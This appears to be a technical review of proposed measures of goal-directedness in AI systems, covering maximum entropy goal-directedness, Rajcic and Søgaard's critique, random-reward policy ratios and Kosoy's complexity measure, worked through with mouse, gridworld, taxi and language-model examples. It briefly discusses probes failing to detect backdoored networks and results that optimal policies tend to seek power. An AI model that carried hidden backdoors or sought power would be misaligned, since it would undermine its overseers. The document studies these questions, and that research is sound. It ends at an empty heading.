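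In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assume that the observer knows how the system's internal state changes. They ask whether each state can be interpreted as a belief so that the beliefs update by Bayes' rule and the actions are optimal for some goal. This method doesn't compare agent and device hypotheses, and it needs no prior over goals or devices. However, the answer depends on the interpretation as well as the system, and the beliefs need not be true of the system's actual surroundings.

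## Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues introduced maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which turns Dennett's idea into a score for how well a goal predicts what a system does. The score depends on the system's policy and environment, so watching the system for longer doesn't change it. Longer observation can strengthen the evidence for agency, but it only makes an estimate of MEG more accurate. Computing MEG requires specifying what a goal predicts about a system that may pursue it well, badly or hardly at all.

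### A mouse and some cheese

The standard example is a mouse in the middle of a row of squares. A piece of cheese lies to the left or right with equal probability. The mouse observes which side the cheese is on, then moves left or right. The candidate utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. MacDermott and colleagues draw this as a causal Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. The cheese's position influences the mouse's move, and the two together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese.

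Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Many policies have that success rate, including one that always finds the cheese on the left but finds it only 60% of the time on the right. Wanting cheese doesn't explain that preference for the left. To avoid assuming anything about the mouse beyond its success rate, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random (highest-entropy) policy with the same rate, which finds the cheese 80% of the time on either side.

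They take such a policy for every level of success the mouse could attain, from never getting the cheese to always getting it, and pick the one that best predicts what the mouse actually does. The score is the amount by which it beats uniform guessing:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ ( ln π′(D | Pa_D) − ln(1/n_D) ) ]

Here π is the mouse's actual policy, and Π_U is the set of the most random policies for the utility function U. The sum runs over the decisions D. Pa_D is whatever directly influences decision D, such as the cheese's position, and n_D is the number of options at D. E_π is the average over what happens when the mouse follows π.

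For a single decision, the policies in Π_U are those of the softmax model, in which each move's probability is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The rationality parameter β can be positive, zero or negative. Zero makes the policy uniform, and a negative value makes the worst move the most likely. When there are several steps, the value of a move takes into account the randomness of the agent's later moves and includes a bonus for that randomness. The bonus keeps the whole policy as random as its success rate permits.

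With utilities of 1 and −1, the odds of the right move are e^(2β) to 1. Setting β = ln 2 makes them 4 to 1, which matches the mouse's 0.8 probability of making that move. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Uniform guessing gets ln 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, setting β to infinity predicts every move with certainty, and MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

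The lopsided mouse also scores 0.19. Its moves are more predictable than those of a mouse that errs equally on both sides, but MEG does not count the extra predictability because it comes from the mouse's preference for the left rather than from the goal.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always goes to it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely the mouse's performance is to be an accident. They mention that one could negate the score of any policy that does worse than chance.

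### Three properties and a theorem

Multiplying the utility function by a nonzero constant or adding a constant to it does not change MEG. This matters because the units of utility are arbitrary. If we fixed β at 1 instead of fitting it, the perfect mouse would score 0.57, and doubling all the utilities would raise its score to 0.67, even though the mouse and its preferences were the same. When β is fitted, doubling the utilities halves β and leaves the score unchanged.

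The score is never below zero and never exceeds the sum of ln n_D over the decisions, where n_D is the number of options at decision D. A uniformly random policy scores zero. A policy reaches the upper bound if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. For example, a system that has four moves and always takes the only good one scores ln 4 = 1.39. If two moves are equally good and the system always takes the same one, the score drops to ln 2 = 0.69, because the most random optimal policy chooses each with probability 1/2. If all four are equally good, the score is zero.

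MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for any utility function whose value it cannot affect. All policies then have the same expected utility, so the most random one is uniform guessing, which is also the baseline that the score is measured against.

The theorem on pseudo-terminal goals concerns things that a system wants only as a means to something else. Let T be the variables that the goal is about and S be variables on the way to them, such that once S is known, the decisions carry no further information about T. Then MEG with respect to S is at least as high as MEG with respect to T, provided that all utility functions over each set of variables are considered. Suppose a mouse gets cheese with probability 0.9 if it presses a lever and 0.1 if it doesn't. If pressing the lever has utility 0.9 and not pressing it has utility 0.1, every policy has the same expected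 utility as it would if cheese were worth 1 and no cheese 0. Wanting to press the lever therefore predicts the mouse's behaviour as well as wanting cheese does.

An agent directed at next week's outcomes must also appear directed at tomorrow's, as long as the description of tomorrow includes everything through which the agent influences next week. An observer can therefore look for signs of a distant goal in the agent's more immediate effects. However, MEG can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that likes pressing levers.

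### Unknown goals

Often nobody has a particular utility function in mind. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown way. For such cases they specify a class of utility functions, compute MEG for each, and take the highest score.

The utility functions in the class have no weights, so an implausible goal counts as much as a plausible one that fits the behaviour equally well. Adding functions to the class can never lower the score, whereas adding them to a mixture like Orseau and colleagues' takes weight away from the others. The score therefore depends on which functions the class includes, and this is usually decided by choosing which variables utility may depend on.

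The mouse example shows how much this choice matters. The table assumes the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and each column allows any utility function of the variables named.

| Mouse | Whether it gets the cheese | Which side it ends up on | Its side and the cheese's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
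| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mouse that always finds the cheese scores zero in the second column because it ends up on each side half the time, as a coin-tosser would. This isn't a counterexample to the theorem, since the mouse's side alone doesn't determine whether it gets the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG can be misleadingly low in this way if a system is directed at something nobody thought to measure. They say a low score means only that evidence for goal-directedness is lacking, so the system may still be goal-directed.

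The triviality problem returns in the last column because the mouse's side is its own action, so every mouse that follows a fixed rule gets the maximum score. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is with respect to the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

### Tests in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a grid four squares high and ten wide. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the top row between them is a cliff. The goal square gives a reward of 10, the cliff squares give −10, and every other square gives −1. With probability 0.3, wind carries the agent one square further up than its move alone would. In the unknown-goal version, the candidate goals were all the utility functions over squares that a small neural network could represent.

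The first experiment measured MEG for ε-greedy policies with ε between 0.1 and 0.9. Both versions of MEG fell almost to zero as ε rose. Between ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the score for the true reward function fell from 2.4 to 0.20, and the best score over all the candidates fell from 26.1 to 2.9.

The starting value of 2.4 is surprisingly low. An optimal policy for a single goal square scored 37.8 in their other experiment, and errors on one move in ten should alone lower the score by only a quarter to a third. The value is probably low because an ε-greedy agent is as likely to step off the cliff as to make a harmless detour, which the choice model can't predict well at any value of β. If so, MEG partly measures whether a system makes the kind of mistakes that the choice model predicts.

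In the other experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the goal easier by extending it along the top row and down the last column, and scored an optimal policy for each size of goal.

| Length of goal region | MEG for the true reward | Highest MEG found over all candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues report that MEG for the true reward decreases as the task gets easier, which is right overall, though it rises slightly at the end. More policies do well when the goal is large, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. If the network can represent the true reward, the right-hand column should never be lower than the middle one. It is lower at length 1, probably because the search missed the best function. MacDermott and colleagues say that their algorithm guarantees only a lower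 bound.

In the bottom row, the agent was optimal for a reward that was the same across the whole region. But it consistently headed for the nearest part of the region, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour much better. Someone who assumed that the best-fitting function was the agent's goal would therefore infer too narrow a goal.

### A change of environment

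MEG averages over the situations that a policy leads to, so the score can change when the environment does. If the cheese is always on the left, a mouse with a habit of going left scores 0.69 for wanting cheese. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the same mouse scores zero. Two almost identical policies can also have very different scores, because one different move at the start may take them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that scoring a system under deliberate changes to its environment might separate its true goals from goals that just happen to fit its behaviour, but they leave this to future work.

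An observer who can only watch also cannot make such changes. Even the basic calculation requires running different policies in the environment, and it may be intractable in large environments.

### Goals out of reach

Rajcic and Søgaard criticise both MEG and its mechanistic alternatives. Some of their counterexamples concern goals that a system cannot influence. In one, a mouse is in a grid that contains no cheese. They argue that every strategy is then equally good, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, and any agent counts as directed at anything it cannot influence. In another, a stone replaces the mouse.

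MEG gives zero in both cases, as it must for any utility function that the system cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may deal with the stone. They object that when the cheese is missing, zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get, so all behaviours are still equally goal-directed. That is true, but it is not a problem for MEG, because the behaviours are equal only in that none of them is goal-directed at all. Zero means the same here as in any other grid, which is that the goal predicts behaviour no better than guessing.

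They think a third case may be an exception. A black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. The score is again zero, because the proof needs only that all policies have the same expected utility, and here they do. This holds even though one could argue that the mouse affects the outcome, since its moves do lead somewhere.

A mouse that wanted the black hole would also score zero. Rajcic and Søgaard want a measure to separate having a goal from being able to reach it, and MEG does this only in part. Suppose a mouse always follows its sense of smell, which leads it the wrong way 20% of the time. The mouse scores 0.19 if the model includes only the cheese's true position. It scores 0.69 if the model also includes what the mouse smells, because following the smell is then the only optimal policy. So MEG can allow for poor senses if the modeller knows about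 them, but it has no comparable way to allow for poor planning.

Everitt and colleagues list MEG, which Everitt helped devise, among the approaches that ignore differences in capability. The newer measure can't handle the stone or the black hole in its current form, although Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that it could. Its formula divides by the difference between the best performance that the system's capabilities allow and random performance, and this difference is zero in both cases. The result is 0/0, which is less informative than the zero that MEG gives.

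### Which cheese?

The objection about granularity is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, or would any piece do? Would it still go if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow? Rajcic and Søgaard raise a related problem about replacing part of a goal's description with something it implies or resembles. Someone who wants to obtain cheese might or might not be satisfied with cream cheese, or with legal rights to the cheese.

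Part of the answer is that these goals often call for different behaviour in some situations. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a rat that wants either a big yellow cheese and a small blue one, or the yellow cheese and a small pink one. We can't tell which by watching it run to the yellow cheese, but we can by offering it the blue and the pink cheese. In MEG, the experimenter would add the colour of the cheese as a variable and compare the scores.

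According to Arghal and colleagues, experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent maximises utility optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, and if the observer sees everything and can design the environments. They consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. Experiments also cannot test every conceivable variation.

The objection succeeds against any claim to have found the one true description of a system's goal, and the CliffWorld agent shows how such a claim can go wrong. The objection is weaker against MEG as a score for a stated utility function. "Obtain cheese" is vague in English, but someone must decide whether legal ownership counts before computing MEG. Having to make this decision is a burden, and MacDermott and colleagues admit that the score may depend on whether a variable has two values or many.

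### Two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that MEG fails when there is more than one agent. For example, two mice might compete for the same cheese, smelling it, observing each other's decisions and moving simultaneously. Each decision depends on the other, so the graph contains a cycle and the usual calculations no longer work. Game theory can get round this by looking for equilibria, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

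As described, the example is inconsistent, because a mouse cannot observe a decision that the other mouse is making at the same moment. If they take turns, the arrows run forward in time and the cycle disappears. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that the second mouse still has to interpret what it sees, because a rival that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. That is a problem for the mouse, but the observer's task is easier. To score one mouse, the observer needs to know only how the other responds to its moves, not how rational players would behave in equilibrium. The observer can therefore treat the rival as part of the environment, like the wind in CliffWorld.

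The remaining difficulty is practical. To learn how the rival responds, the observer has to try different policies on it, and the rival may adapt during these trials. The mouse may also have wrong beliefs about the rival, and then a model built on the rival's true behaviour will predict the mouse badly.

### Goals inside the network

Rajcic and Søgaard's argument against mechanistic accounts mainly targets a classifier that reads a model's activations, the values its neurons take as it runs. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Dylan Xu and Rivera (2024) trained this kind of classifier to distinguish language models that had received feedback on one word fragment per text from models that had received it on every fragment. They treat sparse feedback as a stand-in for more goal-directed training. Their approach is not purely mechanistic, because they base their definition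 on the intentional stance and use the network's internals to estimate it.

One objection is multiple realizability, the idea that different systems, or different parts of one system, may pursue the same goal by quite different mechanisms. To support it, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded.

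The experiment cannot support such a general conclusion. The same kind of test succeeded in *MLDS* (Clemens, 2021). Each network imitated one of five simple machines, and ordinary classifiers trained on the raw weights of 1,000 networks per machine identified the right machine 87% to 100% of the time. With a set of 100 more complicated machines, the best classifier was right 46% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues trained 16,000 image-recognition networks for *Classifying the classifier* (2020) and found that a small run of consecutive weights revealed a great deal about how a network was trained.

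Clemens also failed on one of the five machines, where no classifier could reliably tell normal networks from networks with a hidden backdoor, although the two kinds behave differently. A failed probe may therefore have missed something real. One reason is that the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* that swapping two neurons, together with their connections to the next layer, leaves a network's function unchanged. A layer of ten neurons has more than three million equivalent orderings, and each gives a classifier that reads raw weights a different input. Researchers have since built methods that ignore the order.

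None of these networks pursues a goal in the sense of steering towards an outcome over several steps, so the successes don't show that goals are readable either. Multiple realizability remains a good reason to doubt that a single probe could detect a given goal in every system. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a probe could find one particular system's goal, and Arghal and colleagues partly recovered the goal's location from their model's activations.

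The other conceptual objection is that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse may have learned to search for cheese while being aware only of searching for something yellow. An astronaut may be heading for the Evening Star without knowing that it is Venus. These cases show that internal states alone don't always reveal a goal as we would describe it. MEG can distinguish the mouse's two possible goals, because an experimenter can put down some yellow plastic and see which goal better predicts the mouse's behaviour. Reaching the Evening Star and reaching Venus are the same outcome in every environment, so a utility function over outcomes treats them as one goal, and the difference lies in the astronaut's beliefs.

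Rajcic and Søgaard add evidence from biology, including a study of mice whose brains track progress through a task without necessarily representing the particular goal. This is a problem for definitions like Mark Xu's that require an explicit goal in the mechanism, but not for MEG, which requires only that a goal predict behaviour.

### What the score is relative to

MEG is defined relative to a utility function or a class of them, so anyone reporting a score must say which. The mouse that always goes left scores 0 for cheese and 0.69 for its position, and these scores are compatible. Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion that such scores are not objective therefore does little to weaken MEG.

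MEG is a counterexample to their warning that anyone who probes for intentional behaviour will find it. The coin-tossing mouse scores zero under every utility function, and the 80% mouse never scores more than 0.19. The warning is more accurate for systems that follow a fixed rule, because a large enough class of utility functions always gives them the maximum score. Whether those systems score below the maximum depends entirely on how the class is restricted, and MEG includes no principle for choosing the restrictions.

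Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as heuristics, as long as researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. As an alternative, they recommend watching agents in realistic simulations and recording features such as persistence, without trying to define or detect goals. Simulations would provide more varied behaviour than a row of squares, but an observer who records that a mouse persists still has to say what it persists in doing, and both "going for the cheese" and "going left" could again describe it.

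## Comparing a policy with those that random goals produce

One can ask how often goals in general would lead to a policy, rather than looking for the goal that best fits it, as MEG does. Dylan Xu, Ngo and Soto proposed such a measure in a 2024 forum post, *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, and Xu and Rivera extended it in a paper later that year. The paper uses the same definition as the post but calls the property goal-directedness instead of coherence.

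According to the post, allowing only simple reward functions doesn't fully solve the triviality problem, because a policy can be optimal for many reward functions and a reward function can have many optimal policies. The measure therefore compares two ways of producing policies by how much more likely one is than the other to produce the policy in question.

### Three ways to draw a policy

The environment is a deterministic MDP without rewards. A policy assigns one action to each state, so with 10 states and 4 actions per state there are 4^10 policies, or about a million.

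| Method | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Uniform policy sampling (UPS) | Pick an action at random in every state |
| Uniform reward sampling (URS) | Give every transition a random reward between −1 and 1, then pick an optimal policy for those rewards |
| Uniform sparsity sampling (USS) | Give random rewards to only some of the transitions and none to the rest, then pick an optimal policy |

The goal-directedness of a policy π is the ratio of its probabilities under two of these methods, for example:

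G(π) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS)

The ratio is zero if random rewards never make the policy optimal, and it has no fixed upper limit. A ratio of 1 means that both methods are equally likely to produce the policy. The average ratio under uniform drawing is always 1, so some policies can have a ratio above 1 only if others have a ratio below 1.

Real agents are exactly optimal only for trivial reward functions. Xu and Rivera therefore suggest a version that draws a permitted shortfall at random, then picks a policy whose expected reward falls short of the optimum by no more than that amount.

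### A walker at a fork

Suppose a walker comes to a fork. The left path ends at place X, and the right path leads to a second fork, where the walker can go to place Y or place Z. Each place has a random reward, drawn independently from the same distribution, and the paths have none. There are four policies, because a policy specifies a turn at each fork, even if the walker never reaches the second one.

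| First fork | Second fork | Probability under uniform drawing | Probability under random rewards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Y | 1/4 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| Right | Z | 1/4 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| Left | Y | 1/4 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Left | Z | 1/4 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The three places are equally likely to have the highest reward. If it is at Y, the optimal policy is to go right and then to Y. If it is at X, the optimal policy is to go left. Two policies go left, and which one is optimal depends on whether Y or Z is better, so each gets half of the 1/3 probability.

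The measure draws on *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which proved that optimal policies tend to keep options open in many environments. Suppose going left leads to X, while going right leads to a second fork, between Y and Z. If left is the best choice under some set of rewards, swapping the rewards of X and Y makes right the best choice, and so does swapping those of X and Z. The paper defines the power of a state, roughly, as the average reward an agent can get from there across many reward functions. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, X has a power of 1/2, while the second fork has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two draws.

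### Pursuing a goal or keeping options open

At this fork, the score depends only on how many places each path leads to. A walker that wants X and goes straight there scores 2/3, less than a random policy scores on average. If the right path led to nine places instead of two, the same walker would score 0.2, and any walker that turned right would score 1.8, even if it did so out of habit.

The preference for the right path also depends on how we count policies. Drawing policies uniformly sends half of all walkers left. If we instead gave each of the three possible journeys a probability of 1/3, the baseline would match the random rewards and every journey would score 1.

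The ratio can detect more than open options, though. Suppose a walker is in one of two rooms, A or B, and at each step can stay or switch rooms. Each room has a random reward for every step spent there. There are again four policies.

| Policy | Probability under uniform drawing | Probability under random rewards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A and stay | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Go to B and stay | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
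| Stay in whichever room it is in | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Always change rooms | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Both rooms offer the same options, so the scores reflect only whether the walker's choices in the two rooms fit together. A walker that leaves A for B and then leaves B for A isn't consistently pursuing either room. (If the rewards belonged to transitions instead of rooms, all four policies could be optimal and the contrast would be weaker.)

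The score therefore reflects both consistency and a preference for keeping options open, without separating the two. How much each contributes can vary between environments. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where seeking power is a detour under most reward functions.

Xu and Rivera argue that a goal-directed policy should do well on many reward functions, because this indicates that it can generalise across tasks. But a walker that can pursue different goals goes left when it wants X and right when it wants Y, while a single policy that is optimal for many reward functions takes the same path whichever of those rewards the walker is pursuing. The ratio seems better suited to estimating whether a policy came from optimising some reward than to measuring how well a system pursues its own goal.

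### Why sparse rewards?

Sparsity is a proxy for simplicity, since rewards for a few transitions are easier to specify than rewards for all of them. Sparsity should also favour far-sighted policies.

Suppose staying in a square brings a reward at every step and moving brings nothing, with a discount parameter of 0.9. A walker in a square with a reward of 0.8 per step can collect 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8 by staying. Going to a square three moves away with a reward of 1 per step would bring only 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so the walker stays. If the distant square is the only one with a reward, the walker moves towards it. When rewards are sparse, most choices depend on rewards several steps away.

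At the other extreme are agents that care only about their next reward. If each action has its own independent random reward, every action in a state is equally likely to be the best. URS then gives all policies the same probability, as UPS does, so every policy scores 1. Scores can differ from 1 only when agents care about later rewards. This argument is cleaner than Xu and Rivera's, which is that a short-sighted policy must share its probability with many others that take the same immediate action.

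Sparsity and simplicity are different properties, however. The rule "lose one point for every step" is short, but it assigns a nonzero reward to almost every transition. A function with only ten rewards in arbitrary places is sparser but takes longer to describe. Xu and Rivera say that some notion of compressibility could replace sparsity, and Vanessa Kosoy's more general measure uses the description length of the utility function.

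A policy's score also depends on how sparse the reward functions are. In the small MDPs, the number of rewarded transitions is equally likely to be anything from one to all of them, so on average about half of the transitions have rewards. With only one rewarded transition, many policies would score zero, because few are optimal for any reward function that sparse.

### A ladder of methods

The three methods form a ladder from UPS through URS to USS. A policy's score over the whole ladder is the product of its scores for each step:

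P(π | USS) / P(π | UPS) = [P(π | USS) / P(π | URS)] × [P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS)]

The last ratio measures how much more typical the policy is of optimisation than of chance. The ratio before it shows whether, among policies that are optimal for something, this one is more typical of sparse rewards. A policy that scores 9 for optimisation and 1/3 for sparsity has an overall score of 9 × 1/3 = 3.

At the fork, the second step makes no difference, because each of the three places is equally likely to be the best even when only some have rewards. USS and URS therefore give every policy the same probability.

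Each level is a method of drawing policies, and more than one level can produce the same policy. UPS can produce any policy, including a perfectly goal-directed one. *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies*, another post from the project, adds a fourth method in which only terminal states have rewards. More methods could go between the existing ones, such as giving every state a random value and then drawing rewards consistent with those values.

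### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly in a large environment. Few reward functions make any particular policy optimal, and a tiny change in one reward can change which policy is best. Xu, Ngo and Soto therefore turn the problem round. They draw half of a set of policies by one method and half by the other, then train a classifier to guess which method produced each policy. If p is the probability it gives to URS, Bayes' rule yields:

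G(π) = p / (1 − p)

At the fork, a perfect classifier would assign p = 4/7 to a right-going policy, giving a score of (4/7)/(3/7) = 4/3. It would assign p = 2/5 to a left-going policy, giving a score of (2/5)/(3/5) = 2/3. Here p is a posterior probability about which method produced the policy, not about which goal the policy pursues.

If two methods are very easy to tell apart, p will be close to 0 or 1, where small errors matter a lot. For example, raising p from 0.999 to 0.9999 raises the score from 999 to 9,999. The ladder helps because neighbouring methods should be harder to tell apart, which keeps p further from 0 and 1.

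The ratio has the same form as Orseau and colleagues' evidence for agency, but uses random reward functions as the goals and UPS in place of the devices. Xu and Rivera call UPS a rough approximation and consider the mixture of devices more elegant. Their baseline is also easier to beat, because it gives "always take the first action" the same one-in-a-million probability as any other policy. A mixture that favoured simple devices would give that policy a much higher probability.

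### Experiments with small MDPs

To test the method, Xu, Ngo and Soto generated 10,000 random MDPs with 10 states, 4 actions and a discount parameter of 0.9. Every state had a self-loop, an action that leaves the agent where it is. They used USS to assign rewards to half the MDPs and solved for the optimal policies, then drew random policies for the other half. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network to distinguish the two kinds of policy without access to the rewards.

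They tried three sets of features:

- the policy itself, with the MDP's transitions and discount parameter
- the number of steps before the policy enters a loop, and the length of that loop
- the number of self-loops the policy takes, and the number of states within direct reach of those it visits

Self-loops predicted the label best, followed by the number of reachable states and then the distance to a loop. Policies with fewer self-loops and more reachable states were more likely to be optimal. Combining features raised accuracy by only about 0.01 to 0.04, and the neural network did not do significantly better than the logistic regression.

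The importance of self-loops fits the theory about open options, but it also has a simpler explanation. A random policy takes a self-loop in at least a quarter of the states on average, while an optimal policy takes one only where moving would not bring more reward. A program that never took a self-loop would also pass this part of the test.

Separating URS from UPS gave similar results, but the classifiers could not separate USS from URS. The post reports that USS and URS gave policies nearly equal probabilities in these MDPs, so the experiments provide little evidence about the difference between them. The difference between URS and UPS also depended on the environment. In random MDPs without the guaranteed self-loops, the optimal policies for 10,000 random reward functions were spread almost evenly, and making the rewards sparser did not change this.

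### The taxi tests

Xu and Rivera also used Taxi, a standard test environment with 500 states in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. They trained 50 policies with random rewards in 1% of the states and 50 with random rewards in all of them. Classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart, so the researchers checked whether the classifiers' ratings of other policies made sense.

Many results did not match the researchers' expectations. Taxi's usual reward function gives 20 points for a delivery, so they expected policies trained on it to look somewhat like solutions to sparse rewards, but the classifiers rated them as typical of dense rewards. The researchers then randomly replaced about half of these policies' actions that kept the taxi in place. This change made the policies look even more like solutions to dense random rewards.

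In another test, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, which should have lowered the ratings. The ratings stayed about the same, and they also stayed the same when Xu and Rivera changed every action but preserved whether the taxi stayed put. They took this as strong evidence that the classifiers were measuring something like how often a policy stays in place. The earlier post on Taxi had reported that the ratings matched the researchers' intuitions, but the paper calls the tests inconclusive.

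### The language model test

The last experiment produced the language model classifier that Rajcic and Søgaard criticise. Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model, on school maths problems. They computed the training loss from one random word fragment per text for some copies, from ten for others and from all fragments for the rest. They then trained a classifier to tell one-fragment models from all-fragment models and tested it on models fine-tuned with a different set of maths problems. It rated the one-fragment models as sparsest, the all-fragment models as least sparse and the ten-fragment models in between. A classifier trained on ten-fragment models also rated one-fragment models as sparser, although its training data included none.

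Xu and Rivera report accuracy above 70% for the dense loss. They also tested the classifier on a model trained by direct preference optimization, which gives one training signal per text. The classifier labelled this model as sparse with about 66% accuracy.

These are early results from a single model, and Xu and Rivera warn that the classifiers may have learned quirks of the fine-tuning process. The analogy is also flawed, because a sparse reward function gives an agent a different goal from a dense one, whereas a loss on randomly chosen fragments has the same average as the loss on all fragments. Both kinds of training therefore push the model towards the same predictions, though training on random fragments gives a noisier signal. The classifiers may have detected how much feedback the model received, which need not reflect its goals.

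Nobody appears to have published results from repeating the test on other models. Arghal and colleagues cite the paper as an example of a behavioural approach, but their study uses neither random rewards nor a sparsity classifier.

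## Weighing success against the complexity of the goal

Xu and Rivera describe their ratio as similar to a simplified version of a measure by Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher. Kosoy takes one goal at a time, rather than drawing goals at random, and asks how long a program must be to pursue it as well as the policy does. A policy scores highly if the goal is short to state but only long programs can match the policy's success.

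Like Shimi, she measures length by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. Switching programming languages changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

### Goal-directed intelligence

A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if some utility function U and some prior over environments ζ meet this condition for every policy π′:

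If E_ζ[U | π′] ≥ E_ζ[U | π], then K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + g

- E_ζ[U | π] is the utility that π can expect in an environment drawn from ζ.
- ζ represents the agent's beliefs about its environment before it acts. It is not a prior over goals.
- K(π′) and K(U) are the complexities of the rival policy and the utility function.
- ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior, which favours environments with short programs. D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far ζ departs from ζ₀. It is zero if the two are the same and infinite if ζ rules out something that ζ₀ allows.

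Suppose a goal takes 200 bits to describe, the agent's prior is ζ₀ itself, and the shortest program that does as well as the agent takes 1,000 bits. Then g is 1,000 − 200 − 0 = 800.

Since π always does as well as itself, g can never exceed K(π). A mouse that always goes left therefore scores close to zero, because the description "go left" is hardly longer than the description of any goal that could explain it. By contrast, MEG gave the same mouse the maximum score for the side it ended up on.

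This avoids the triviality problem. A utility function that rewards exactly what the policy does must contain a description of the policy, so K(U) is about as large as K(π), and g is about zero. If the 1,000-bit program above were assigned the goal of doing whatever it does, g would be roughly 1,000 − 1,000. A commenter objected that wrapping a policy in a reward function adds only a few bits, so every policy has a reward function about as simple as itself. Kosoy replied that even a few extra bits are far too many, because a high g requires the goal to be much simpler than the policy.

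An observer could also inflate g by attributing strange beliefs to the agent. A policy that copies a sequence of 1,000 coin tosses is sensible for an agent that expects terrible punishment for any other sequence. Kosoy intended the divergence to prevent this, but as written the penalty is small. If ζ gives 99% probability to the punishing world and 1% to ζ₀, the divergence is at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, however long the sequence is. Unless the utility function discounts the future steeply, no short program can do as well as this policy, so it gets a high g.

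Kosoy's later version, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), closes this gap by taking the agent's prior from a universal computer and counting the length of the computer's description along with the goal's. A computer whose prior favoured the punishing world would need the coin tosses in its description. A policy's score is the highest that any combination of a computable utility function and a universal computer gives it. Kosoy interprets this score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency.

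### Higher g, higher utility

For a fixed goal and prior, a policy with a higher g also has a higher expected utility. Suppose π₁ has a g of 800 and π₂ has a g of 500, but π₂ does at least as well as π₁. Then every policy that does at least as well as π₂ also does at least as well as π₁, so its program must be long enough to meet the condition for 800. This would give π₂ a g of at least 800, which contradicts its g of 500, so π₁ must have the higher expected utility.

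Conversely, a policy that does better can't have a lower g, but its g may be the same if the improvement doesn't require a longer program. The proof also doesn't apply to comparisons between policies with different goals, so a g of 800 for chess and a g of 500 for gardening don't show which agent comes closer to achieving its goal.

### The trouble with short search programs

Some very capable optimisers have short descriptions. For example, a program can consist of a utility function, a general search procedure and a limit on how long to search. In the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader argued informally that such a program could score low however well it performed. If the search procedure takes 300 bits, the program is only a little more than 300 bits longer than its goal, so its g for that goal can't be much more than 300. Raising the search limit hardly raises this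 bound, because even a very large number can be written in a few symbols.

The proof above makes this worse, because it shows that any policy that does less well than the search program on the same goal, with the same prior, can't have a higher g. The limit of roughly 300 bits therefore applies to almost every realistic agent with that goal. Policies with higher scores exist, but they have to outperform all such searches. A similar limit affected the test of agents against devices under Solomonoff weights, where a device could contain a general planner.

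Kosoy agreed that this was important and said she regarded the version with unlimited computation as a toy model. Her original proposal already included an alternative complexity measure that also counts the time and memory used to prepare and run the policy. It takes the logarithm of the running time, so a brute-force search over n bits adds roughly as much complexity as writing n bits into the program. A search through 2^500 plans then adds about 500 bits to the policy's complexity. The goal's complexity is much lower if checking whether a plan achieves it is quick. This version accounts for the difficulty of finding good actions, which seems closer to what people mean by pursuing a goal intelligently. Its results depend on the weights assigned to time and memory.

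### Success against random policies

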